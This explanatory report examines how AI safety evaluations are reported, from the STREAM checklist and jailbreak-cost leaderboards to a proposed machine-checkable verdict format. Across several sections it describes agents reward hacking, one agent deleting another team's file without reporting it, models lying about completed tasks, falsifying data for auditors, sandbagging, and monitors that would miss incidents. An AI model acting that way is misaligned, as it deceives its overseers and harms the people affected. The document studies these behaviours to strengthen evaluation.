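| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would prove it wrong, forecasts, time allowed for review before release, and any disagreements |

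The STREAM checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives (a human either graded the test or did not), which leaves 23 criteria. Each has minimum requirements for partial credit and a longer list for full credit. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

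Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria, which all three had helped to write, to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded each item separately, and then all three met to settle differences. They also invited the companies to object. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so low marks do not mean that they ignored it.

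Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, and eight of those in full. No single report came close to 16. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reporting was probably worse.

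No report met the remaining seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission is serious for anyone who wants to turn a report's prose into a decision rule, because the rule needs an acceptance limit and the reports don't give one.

Reed and colleagues give examples of how a missing detail can mislead. In one, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems. In that version the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. The test's makers later ran both models on their recommended version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. A developer that relied on the easier version to compare the models would have concluded that o3 was no more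 capable than o1.

The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the humans took the harder version of the test. These results do not refute Google DeepMind's determination, since an expert-level score on a quiz does not show that a model can get someone through a bottleneck. Without the human scores, though, readers could not see that the determination needed explaining.

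Under STREAM, reports should also state which safeguards were active during a test, and many have done this poorly. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that most companies reported results from either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. A low score with safeguards on may reflect only refusals, which a single jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards) could undo.

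### What later reports changed

Anthropic has since partly answered Stein-Perlman's complaint. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its overall assessment of misalignment on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. A section on limitations lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested. A critic can now name the claim that is wrong, which was hard to do with a table of scores followed by a verdict. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but a model's opinion of the case for its own safety should carry little weight.

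The same document records changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can compare verdicts from before and after these changes only if each is labeled with the version of the threshold used.

Disputes have continued despite the better structure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next system card in November. He complained in a section heading that readers were "being gaslit" about one of the card's two autonomy threat models. He also described its alignment section as a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment. Updates save work for the developer and regular readers, but new readers have to find the earlier document to understand the verdict.

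The summary of the September card still describes hacking ability mainly by comparison. Anthropic says that across its internal tests, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the older Mythos 5. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### Outside evaluators and their access

How outside evaluators' findings are published depends on their arrangement with the developer. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies, records two kinds. In one, evaluators may publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their text. In the other, the company writes its own summary of their findings, and so controls which reasons reach the public. METR, which tests how well models work on their own, labels its evaluation reports by arrangement. Its *Our current approach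 to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developer.

Developers have reasons to welcome outside evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety mitigations. But an evaluator that needs a developer's permission for early access may be reluctant to annoy it. An evaluator that tests models after release, through the same interface as any customer, can publish what it likes but cannot test the model without its safeguards. FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish results from this kind of post-release testing, although the Future of Life Institute lists both among the organisations that have tested models for developers before release.

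### A price for breaking a model

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it did so because developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model. Such descriptions cannot show whether a model is secure by a common standard or how it compares with a competitor's model.

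*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They built 1,500 attacks from known building blocks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in an area and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. In the last round, they used all 72 requests and counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" for that model and area if it succeeded on at least three quarters.

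| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The price assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is more useful for ranking models than as a market price. For the two models on which no attack succeeded, it is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still be among them. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which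 can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

Three automated graders, all using GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If those rates held for every attack, one would have to succeed on about 98 per cent of requests to score the 75 per cent needed to count. In biology, where the graders missed 33 per cent, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67 per cent. The rates clearly vary, because the expert attacks did include ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the misses favour the developer by raising the success rate an attack needs in order to count.

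Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the ranking would hold because the error rates were similar across models. That seems right for the ranking, given gaps this large, but it is a weaker defence of the zeros. Attacks rarely succeed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so there were probably few successes from which to estimate how many the graders miss. The researchers also define a universal jailbreak inconsistently, in one place as succeeding on more than 75 per cent of requests and in another as at least 75 per cent. An attack that works on exactly 54 of the 72 requests would count only under the second definition, which shows why a decision rule has to be exact.

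Alongside the prices, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can meet it with defences that others have described publicly and already use in their products, so a fail shows that better engineering would have stopped the attack. A pass shows only that the model resisted the attacks tried, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The UK AI Security Institute took a similar position some years ago in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, where it judged the science too immature for evaluations to serve as certification.

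The public version of the study leaves out details of the attacks that worked. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

### Rates without a verdict

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contains 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, grouped into nine risk areas. Gray Swan calls four of these areas catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each report gives a rate for each hazard, but the overview has no pass mark, so readers must decide what rate is acceptable. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also means that outsiders cannot check them.

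| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A rate per attempt needs interpretation because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards within about 50 tries and Gemini 4 Neon's within about 12. But real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who keeps using a poor method will keep failing and one who learns will improve. The developer may also close the account long before the fiftieth try.

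FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most requests in an area, while Gray Swan measures how often individual attempts succeed. A model could have no universal jailbreaks and still fail against 2 per cent of attempts, so a zero from FAR.AI and a positive rate from Gray Swan would be consistent. If both published only "safeguards: pass", readers could not tell that they had measured different things.

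The last column measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent fools the scoring system instead of doing its job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is wide enough to be informative even with 25 scenarios, but the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent probably is not, because a different set of scenarios could easily reverse it.

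The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects a stronger interpretation of these results, that everyday cheating predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because it measures cheating on ordinary tasks.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. About three quarters of the participants never broke a model, so when a red team finds nothing, that may be due more to the team than to the model's robustness.

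Other outside evaluators condense their results further, into scores or grades. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under attack. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a developer cannot reach the top by making its model refuse everything. But two models can get the same score for opposite faults, such as helping attackers and refusing chemistry students' harmless questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives letter grades from A+ to F to companies rather than models, in areas that include risk assessment and governance, so readers can learn little from a grade about whether any particular model is safe to use.

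### What follows a bad result

Publishing a failure does not oblige the developer to act on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, traced what happened after outside evaluators reported problems. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

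The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 (86 per cent). They counted only concrete measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and only if the company explicitly attributed the measure to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and the action was binding in just one case.

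The 86 per cent figure measures public evidence, not inaction. Companies often fix security flaws quietly, sometimes for good reason, since an announcement can point attackers to users who have not yet updated. Grok 4.5, for example, resisted the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but under the Belfer Center's definition this improvement would count as a response only if the developer publicly linked it to an outside finding. No one outside the companies, including the researchers, can tell quiet repairs from neglect. A fixed code for each failure would at least let a developer state which failure it had repaired without describing the attack. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up like those in food, drugs and transport.

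Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's own safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal added that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

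OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a flagship release and admitting why in general terms. Jain's statement amounts to a fail verdict and the area tested, and the two failure modes came from a newspaper. Readers could not check which tests the model had failed, how often it had deceived anyone, or what rate OpenAI's standard allows. "More deception" also needs a point of comparison. If the standard had stayed the same, the model was presumably worse than those OpenAI had already released, but if OpenAI had tightened it, an earlier model might have failed too. A tighter standard is plausible, since OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

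OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and it cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on Gray Swan's test. The tracker reports on released models, so the public has no figure from that test for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. Without that figure, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault that led it to shelve the model, or whether the test would have caught it.

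## What would a result that a machine can check contain?

The public had no numbers or rule to check OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra against. A machine-checkable result would put the numbers, the rule and the verdict in named fields, so a program could read them and test whether they are consistent. AI researchers have built a shared format for the numbers, Every Eval Ever, and computer security has formats for verdicts and reasons. A safety verdict needs parts of both, plus a few fields that neither has.

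### What software can check

Software might check four separate things, and a record can satisfy one check while failing another.

| Check | What the program does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Confirms that the required fields are there, that numbers are numbers, and that codes come from the fixed list | The record and a schema (a formal description of the allowed fields) |
| Derivation | Applies the decision rule to the recorded data and compares the outcome with the published verdict | The record and an exact rule |
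| Authenticity | Confirms who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since | A digital signature and the issuer's public key |
| Repeatability | Runs the test again and compares the outcomes | The tasks, the harness, the model and enough computing power |

Checking a record's form is easy, but a record with an invented score can still pass. Checking the derivation catches a verdict that doesn't follow from the score, but this requires a rule exact enough for a program to run. The determinations in model reports mostly lack such a rule and use terms, such as "consistently", that a program can't apply.

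Authenticity usually depends on a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash. The issuer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, although an issuer can still sign a false record.

Repeating a test is expensive, and the outcomes can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran 14 simple benchmarks on three small open models and compared the scores, item by item, with those that Stanford's HELM project had published. They could not compare scores on one benchmark because the two runs had no items in common. Both had 1,000 items with identical numbering, but an update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows from which the test drew its sample. On another benchmark, one model's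 published answers were blank and scored zero because the model had begun each answer with a line break, which the testing software treated as the end of the answer. On a third, which allows some randomness in the model's answers, about 92 per cent of the scores matched. Tests of AI agents have many more settings that could differ.

Chance alone can also reverse a borderline verdict. If a model's true success rate is 14 per cent and the rule allows at most 14 successes in 100, the model would pass a second test on 100 fresh tasks only about 57 per cent of the time. Failing that second test would be weak evidence that the first testers made a mistake.

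None of the four checks shows that the test measured the right thing. If testers ran UK AISI's simulated network attack with too small a token budget, the record could satisfy all four, and every rerun would produce the same misleading zero.

### Every Eval Ever

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the Every Eval Ever project in February 2026, according to its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The project addresses the confusion caused when testers use different harnesses. For example, they have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for one model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By May 2026 the project's public database held more than 200,000 results, on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record is a file in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, and describes one run of one model in up to five blocks.

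The source block records who ran the test and whether the contributor took the result from a run or copied it from a paper or leaderboard. One field gives the evaluator's relationship to the model, such as developer or independent third party. That distinction matters a great deal for a safety verdict, but contributors have applied it inconsistently. For example, a website that republishes a developer's score might appear to be an independent evaluator. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists this inconsistency as an open problem.

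The model block gives the model's name and how the testers accessed it, either through a company's online service or with software on their own machines. The same model can give different answers through different services, yet 98 per cent of the results in the database don't identify the service. Some model names omit the release date, so two records with the same name can refer to different versions. There is no separate field for recording which safeguards were active.

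Generation settings include how random the model's answers may be and how long they may get. For agents, this block can also hold the available tools, the limits on each attempt and the number of retries, so a token budget would go here. But the block is optional, and only 23 per cent of results include a maximum length, on average across the 31 reporting formats from which the project has collected data.

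The results block holds each score and the information needed to interpret it. One field states whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. Lower is also better in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a program that ranked high scores first would put the most dangerous model at the top. Other fields give the scale and the uncertainty. The block also needs to say how the score was calculated, because testers can use the same name for different calculations. Batzner and colleagues give two values of "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B. The values are 5.47 and 8.79, although both come from the same predictions, because one tester divided the total error by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

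The last block, instance-level data, is an optional companion file with one line for each task. Each line can contain the prompt, the model's answer, the score, the tokens used, errors such as refusals and timeouts, and, for an agent, every tool call. The main record can include a hash of this file, so a program can confirm that it has the right file. The program can then count the solved tasks and compare the count with the headline score.

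Before a record enters the database, software checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of content, that coded fields contain only permitted values, and that any companion file exists. It warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. These checks mostly cover the record's form. The schema has no field for a signature and no verdict for a program to recompute.

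Nobody edits a record once the maintainers have accepted it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the maintainers mark the old one as superseded and link it to the replacement. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a brief reason, so that earlier analyses still work. Batzner and colleagues call this policy a proposal, because no one had yet disputed a record. The policy would suit safety verdicts well, since a developer couldn't quietly replace a fail with a pass. When two valid runs give conflicting results, the maintainers keep both without deciding which is correct, but a regulator would have to decide.

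The schema is still changing. The July review had 79 open comments and none resolved. One reviewer pointed out that an average over a suite of tests has the same structure in the file as a score on a single test, so a program can't distinguish the two. That would be a serious fault in a safety verdict, because a good average can hide one very bad result.

### What a safety verdict needs in addition

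A record in this format could show that a model solved 14 of 100 tasks, but not whether that was acceptable. To determine that, a program needs the requirement with its version number, the tolerance limit, and the decision rule. It also needs reason codes, which distinguish a model that was too capable from a test that went wrong, and validity conditions, which define when the verdict holds.

The validator rejects any top-level field that the schema doesn't define. Developers could put the missing items in the "additional_details" field, which accepts almost anything. Programs could then read them, but the validator would accept a tolerance limit even if it were a word instead of a number. A safety verdict therefore needs its own schema, which could build on the existing one.

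The schema should also be stricter than the one from Batzner and colleagues, which deliberately requires very few fields because a demanding format would exclude most existing results. That is sensible for a research archive, but in a verdict on a dangerous capability, an unreported token budget may be the reason the model appeared safe. The schema could accept a record without a budget but not let it support a pass.

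### Formats from computer security

**OSCAL**, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's format for security assessments of computer systems. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, a results file must link to an assessment plan. The file also contains observations with their evidence, the risks the assessor identified, and findings, which can include a conclusion about whether the system met an objective. OSCAL would therefore link a verdict to its requirement and to a plan. If testers published the plan before testing, readers could see whether they had changed the pass-fail rule after seeing the score.

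NIST's *Assessment Plan Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index* allows only two states for an objective, "satisfied" and "not-satisfied". An optional reason can be "pass", "fail", "other" or any code that an organisation defines. A test that ended early because the harness crashed would probably have to be recorded as "not-satisfied" with the reason "other", and a reader who looked only at the state would take it for a fail. Each developer could also invent its own vocabulary of reason codes.

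Tools already compute verdicts in this area. Lula produces OSCAL findings from the observations of automated checks, according to Lula's *Assessment Results*. The research organisation MITRE has a related format. According to MITRE's *HDF Results*, a requirement takes the status of its worst individual result unless someone has recorded an override, such as a waiver. For AI, taking the worst result is right when every part of a requirement must hold, but too strict when a pass on any one part is enough.

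**SARIF** is a format for the output of programs that examine software for faults without running it. The standards body OASIS published its specification, *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0*, in 2023. Developers often use several such programs, and OASIS designed the format to let them combine the results. Each result can refer to the rule behind it and has a "kind", which may be pass, fail, open, review, informational or not applicable.

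The "open" kind would fill an important gap. In OASIS's *Change draft for #317*, a committee member explains that some tools try to prove whether code breaks a rule. If a tool finds no violation but can't prove there is none, the result is open. An evaluation result is also open if a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token cap, or if a red team finds nothing in two days. SARIF cautiously treats a result with no kind as a fail. A developer that disputes a finding can attach a suppression with a justification and a status of accepted, under review or rejected, and the finding stays in the file.

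**VEX**, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, deals with a different problem. Most software contains components written by others, and when someone discovers a flaw in a component, customers want to know which products it endangers. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency, gives four possible statuses for a product: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" can add one of five codes:

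- the component is not in the product
- the component is there, but without the vulnerable code
- an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code
- the product never runs the vulnerable code
- built-in protections already block the attack

Each status applies to one version of a product. In an example from CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), a company states that version 4.2 of its product is not affected by Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, because the company removed the vulnerable code before shipping.

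VEX is the closest of these formats to a coded reason for a pass. If someone published a jailbreak that worked on many models, each developer could issue a status and a reason code for each version of its own models. Some reason codes are likely to stay true longer than others. If the vulnerable code is missing from version 4.2, it will always be missing from that version. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains that "not in execute path" means the code is present but unused in the current configuration, so a change of settings could make the product vulnerable. Similarly, a model that is safe because it lacks a skill is likely to stay safe longer than one that is safe because a filter blocks the request.

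CISA describes these justifications as assertions. Software can read the code and act on it, but the supplier may be wrong. None of the three formats has a standard field for a tolerance limit or a guard band either, probably because most security requirements concern facts without much sampling error, such as whether a password is encrypted.

### A record for 14 tasks in 100

Suppose the model that solved 14 of 100 dangerous tasks is called Egret, and the testers examined it as the developer had deployed it, with a filter on and no internet access. A short record might look like this. The model, codes and format are fictional, and the hash and signature are shortened.

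```json
{
  "schema": "safety-verdict-0.1",
  "model": "example/egret",
  "checkpoint": "2026-11-20",
  "safeguards": "filter-7",
  "permissions": ["shell"],
  "requirement": "NI-2.v1",
  "tolerance_limit": 0.20,
  "decision_rule": "GB-95.v1",
  "token_budget": 50000000,
  "tasks": 100,
  "solved": 14,
  "failure_modes": [],
  "validity": {"TASKS-REFUSED": 0, "TASKS-BROKEN": 0},
  "verdict": "met",
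  "valid_until": "2027-03-31",
  "samples_hash": "4be1...",
  "signature": "a90c..."
}
```

A program would recompute the verdict as follows.

1. It checks the form. Every required field is present, the codes are in the vocabulary, and the number of solved tasks is a whole number between 0 and 100.
2. It looks up NI-2.v1 in a public register and confirms that the tolerance limit is 20 per cent.
3. It looks up GB-95.v1. The rule sets a guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties, calculated from the observed score, and lists the validity problems that rule out a pass.
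4. It calculates a score of 14 per cent and an acceptance limit of 14.3 per cent.
5. It finds no refused or broken tasks, so nothing rules out a pass.
6. Since 14 is below 14.3, it computes "met", which matches the published verdict.

The register has to define the rule in full, including the formula for the uncertainty, or two programs could reach different verdicts on Egret. The explicit zeros under "validity" also matter, because an empty list could mean either that the testers found no problems or that they never looked.

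Now suppose that Egret solved 15 tasks and failed, and someone changed the verdict from "not met" to "met". For a score of 15 per cent the acceptance limit is 14.1, so the program computes "not met" and reports the mismatch. The signature check would also catch the change if an outsider had made it. But a developer that falsifies its own record can sign it again, and then only the recomputation exposes the change.

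A more careful cheat would also change the number of solved tasks from 15 to 14. The record would then be consistent, so a program would need the companion file, which contains 15 successes, to detect the change.

The same program would miss a false token budget. If the testers capped each attempt at 5 million tokens but reported 50 million, the program would still confirm the pass, because the field has the right form, the signature is genuine, and the calculation never uses the budget. Checking the companion file could reveal that no attempt had used more than 5 million tokens, which would at least be suspicious. A rerun at 50 million might find more solved tasks. Both checks need material that could help an attacker, so an auditor or a regulator would probably do them.

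### When a result expires

A pass applies to one configuration of a product, and developers change their products often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and validity conditions, and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

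Egret's record names a checkpoint, a filter and a set of permissions, so a program could compare them with the configuration that the developer currently offers. If the developer replaced filter-7 with filter-8, the status would change from "met" to "lapsed". "Lapsed" means only that nobody has tested this combination, and the new filter might be better than the old one. The verdict would also lapse if the developer gave Egret internet access, even with the same model and filter, because the model could now do things that it couldn't do in the test.

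Each record should list the changes that would invalidate its result, because these differ from test to test. A new filter doesn't affect a capability test run with the safeguards off, but a new tool or checkpoint could change its outcome, as a later checkpoint did for Mythos Preview.

It is hard to decide how strict that list should be. If every small update ended a verdict, developers would spend much of their time retesting, or most verdicts would lapse and readers would learn to ignore the label. If only major releases ended a verdict, a series of small changes could produce a model that nobody had tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and continuous automated monitoring of the rest. For a model, a minor update could trigger a short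 retest on a sample of the tasks, with the full evaluation only if the score changed.

A verdict can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed. Someone may discover a better way to elicit a capability, or falling prices may put a larger token budget within an attacker's reach. Comparing configurations would not detect either change, so a record also needs an expiry date. OSCAL results can include one, and MITRE's format applies one to exceptions, so that a waiver stops counting after that date. If a standards body updated its tests every quarter, as Hassabis has proposed, three months would be a natural limit.

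New evidence can arrive before that date. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template for human readers that links each outside risk assessment to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. It also proposes that developers publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with deadlines for a reply. After a successful challenge, the record could be marked as retracted, with a reason, and stay visible.

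Automatic expiry still relies on the developer to report changes. Customers who use a model through an online service cannot see which checkpoint or filter handles their requests. If the developer changed the filter and left "filter-7" in its published configuration, every program would still show Egret's verdict as valid. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could compare the published configuration with the filter in use.

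## Which reasons would the codes have to name, and can they be assigned reliably?

Egret's record had an empty list of failure modes and only two validity codes. A working vocabulary would need many more codes, and evaluators already publish most of the findings it would have to cover. Some of these findings concern the model or its safeguards. Others are doubts about the test, which affect how far anyone can trust a model's score without making the model better or worse.

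### Findings about the model

A capability code would record that a model can do something dangerous and which threshold that ability reaches. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test in which the model spent days searching widely used software for flaws. GPT-5.5 found credible leads but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity but not the "Critical" one. A "capability present" code with no level would lose that distinction.

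The code also needs a counting rule. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated attack scenarios and labelled a scenario "PASS" if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts gets a "PASS" about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 got a "PASS" on 14 scenarios, each of which would count against it in a safety record. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 scenarios, but its average success rate was only 26 per cent. If the maximum allowed were 50 per cent, the model would fail if testers counted solved scenarios and pass if they used the average success rate.

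Tendency codes would cover harmful things that a model does without being asked. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reports that in 2025 GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and in 29 per cent of samples the model lied about having completed it, against 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action. A single code for deception would group a false claim about finishing a programming task with falsified regulatory data, so the vocabulary should distinguish what the model misrepresented and to whom.

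Tendencies also depend on the setting. Apollo found that the goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was, so a code means little without a description of the scenario. Codes for tendencies are the least settled part of the vocabulary, and OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators explicitly leaves open how to test for misalignment.

### Findings about safeguards

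A safeguard code should identify the layer that failed. Experts testing GPT-5.5's biological safeguards got past the model's own refusals with sustained effort, but a classifier (a separate program that screens for misuse) caught the serious cases. OpenAI could truthfully have reported either that the model failed or that the whole system succeeded.

Anthropic made a similar comparison in September 2026, checking which protections would have caught three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

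| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers on the public model Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that screen a coding agent's actions | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one |

The code should also record how much effort the attack took. OpenAI reports in its playbook that UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The team had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the bypass in place across requests. A test with simple prompts might have missed the jailbreak and would have supported only a narrower claim. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs $5 and 2 per cent succeed, each success costs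 $250 on average, which many attackers could afford. A coded record could use cost bands, much as FAR.AI's leaderboard lists a dollar price for each model.

### Doubts about the test

OpenAI's playbook lists five hazards that can make a score misleading.

| Hazard | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring and gets credit without doing the work | Too high |
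| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it might be able to do | Too low |
| Contamination | Tasks, answers or close variants were in the training data, or the model could find them during the test | Too high |
| Broken problems | Files are missing, tools are unreliable, or the scoring is wrong or unfair | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms when it shows awareness of being evaluated | Too low |

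In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low can produce a false pass. Refusals, broken problems and sandbagging can lower the score, so they are more dangerous than contamination, which can raise it and is more likely to hold back a model that was safe enough. A refusal obscures the result of a capability test but is the desired result in a safeguard test, so the record has to state which claim the test was meant to support.

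SecureBio, which builds biology tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90 per cent of the questions on two of its tests, but scored higher than a newer model on the questions they answered. As with Heron, the score then depends on how testers count refusals, and the gap between the possible scores can be much wider. A model that refuses 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 14 of the other 40 has solved 14 per cent of all the tasks but 35 per cent of those it attempted. The higher figure could overstate the model's ability if it refused the harder tasks.

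To address contamination, OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. The record should show whether anyone ran that check.

The categories overlap. OpenAI defines broken problems as a cause of underperformance, but its examples include test environments that contain a hidden file of answers. A model that reads the file scores too high, and it has also hacked the test, so one careful reviewer might reasonably blame the environment and another the model.

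### Cheating in METR's time-horizon tests

METR summarises a model's ability to work alone as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it expects the model to complete half the time. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a safety requirement set a limit of 12 hours, coding those runs as cheating would change the verdict from fail to pass.

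A code for cheating also has to indicate what the testers did with the affected runs. METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
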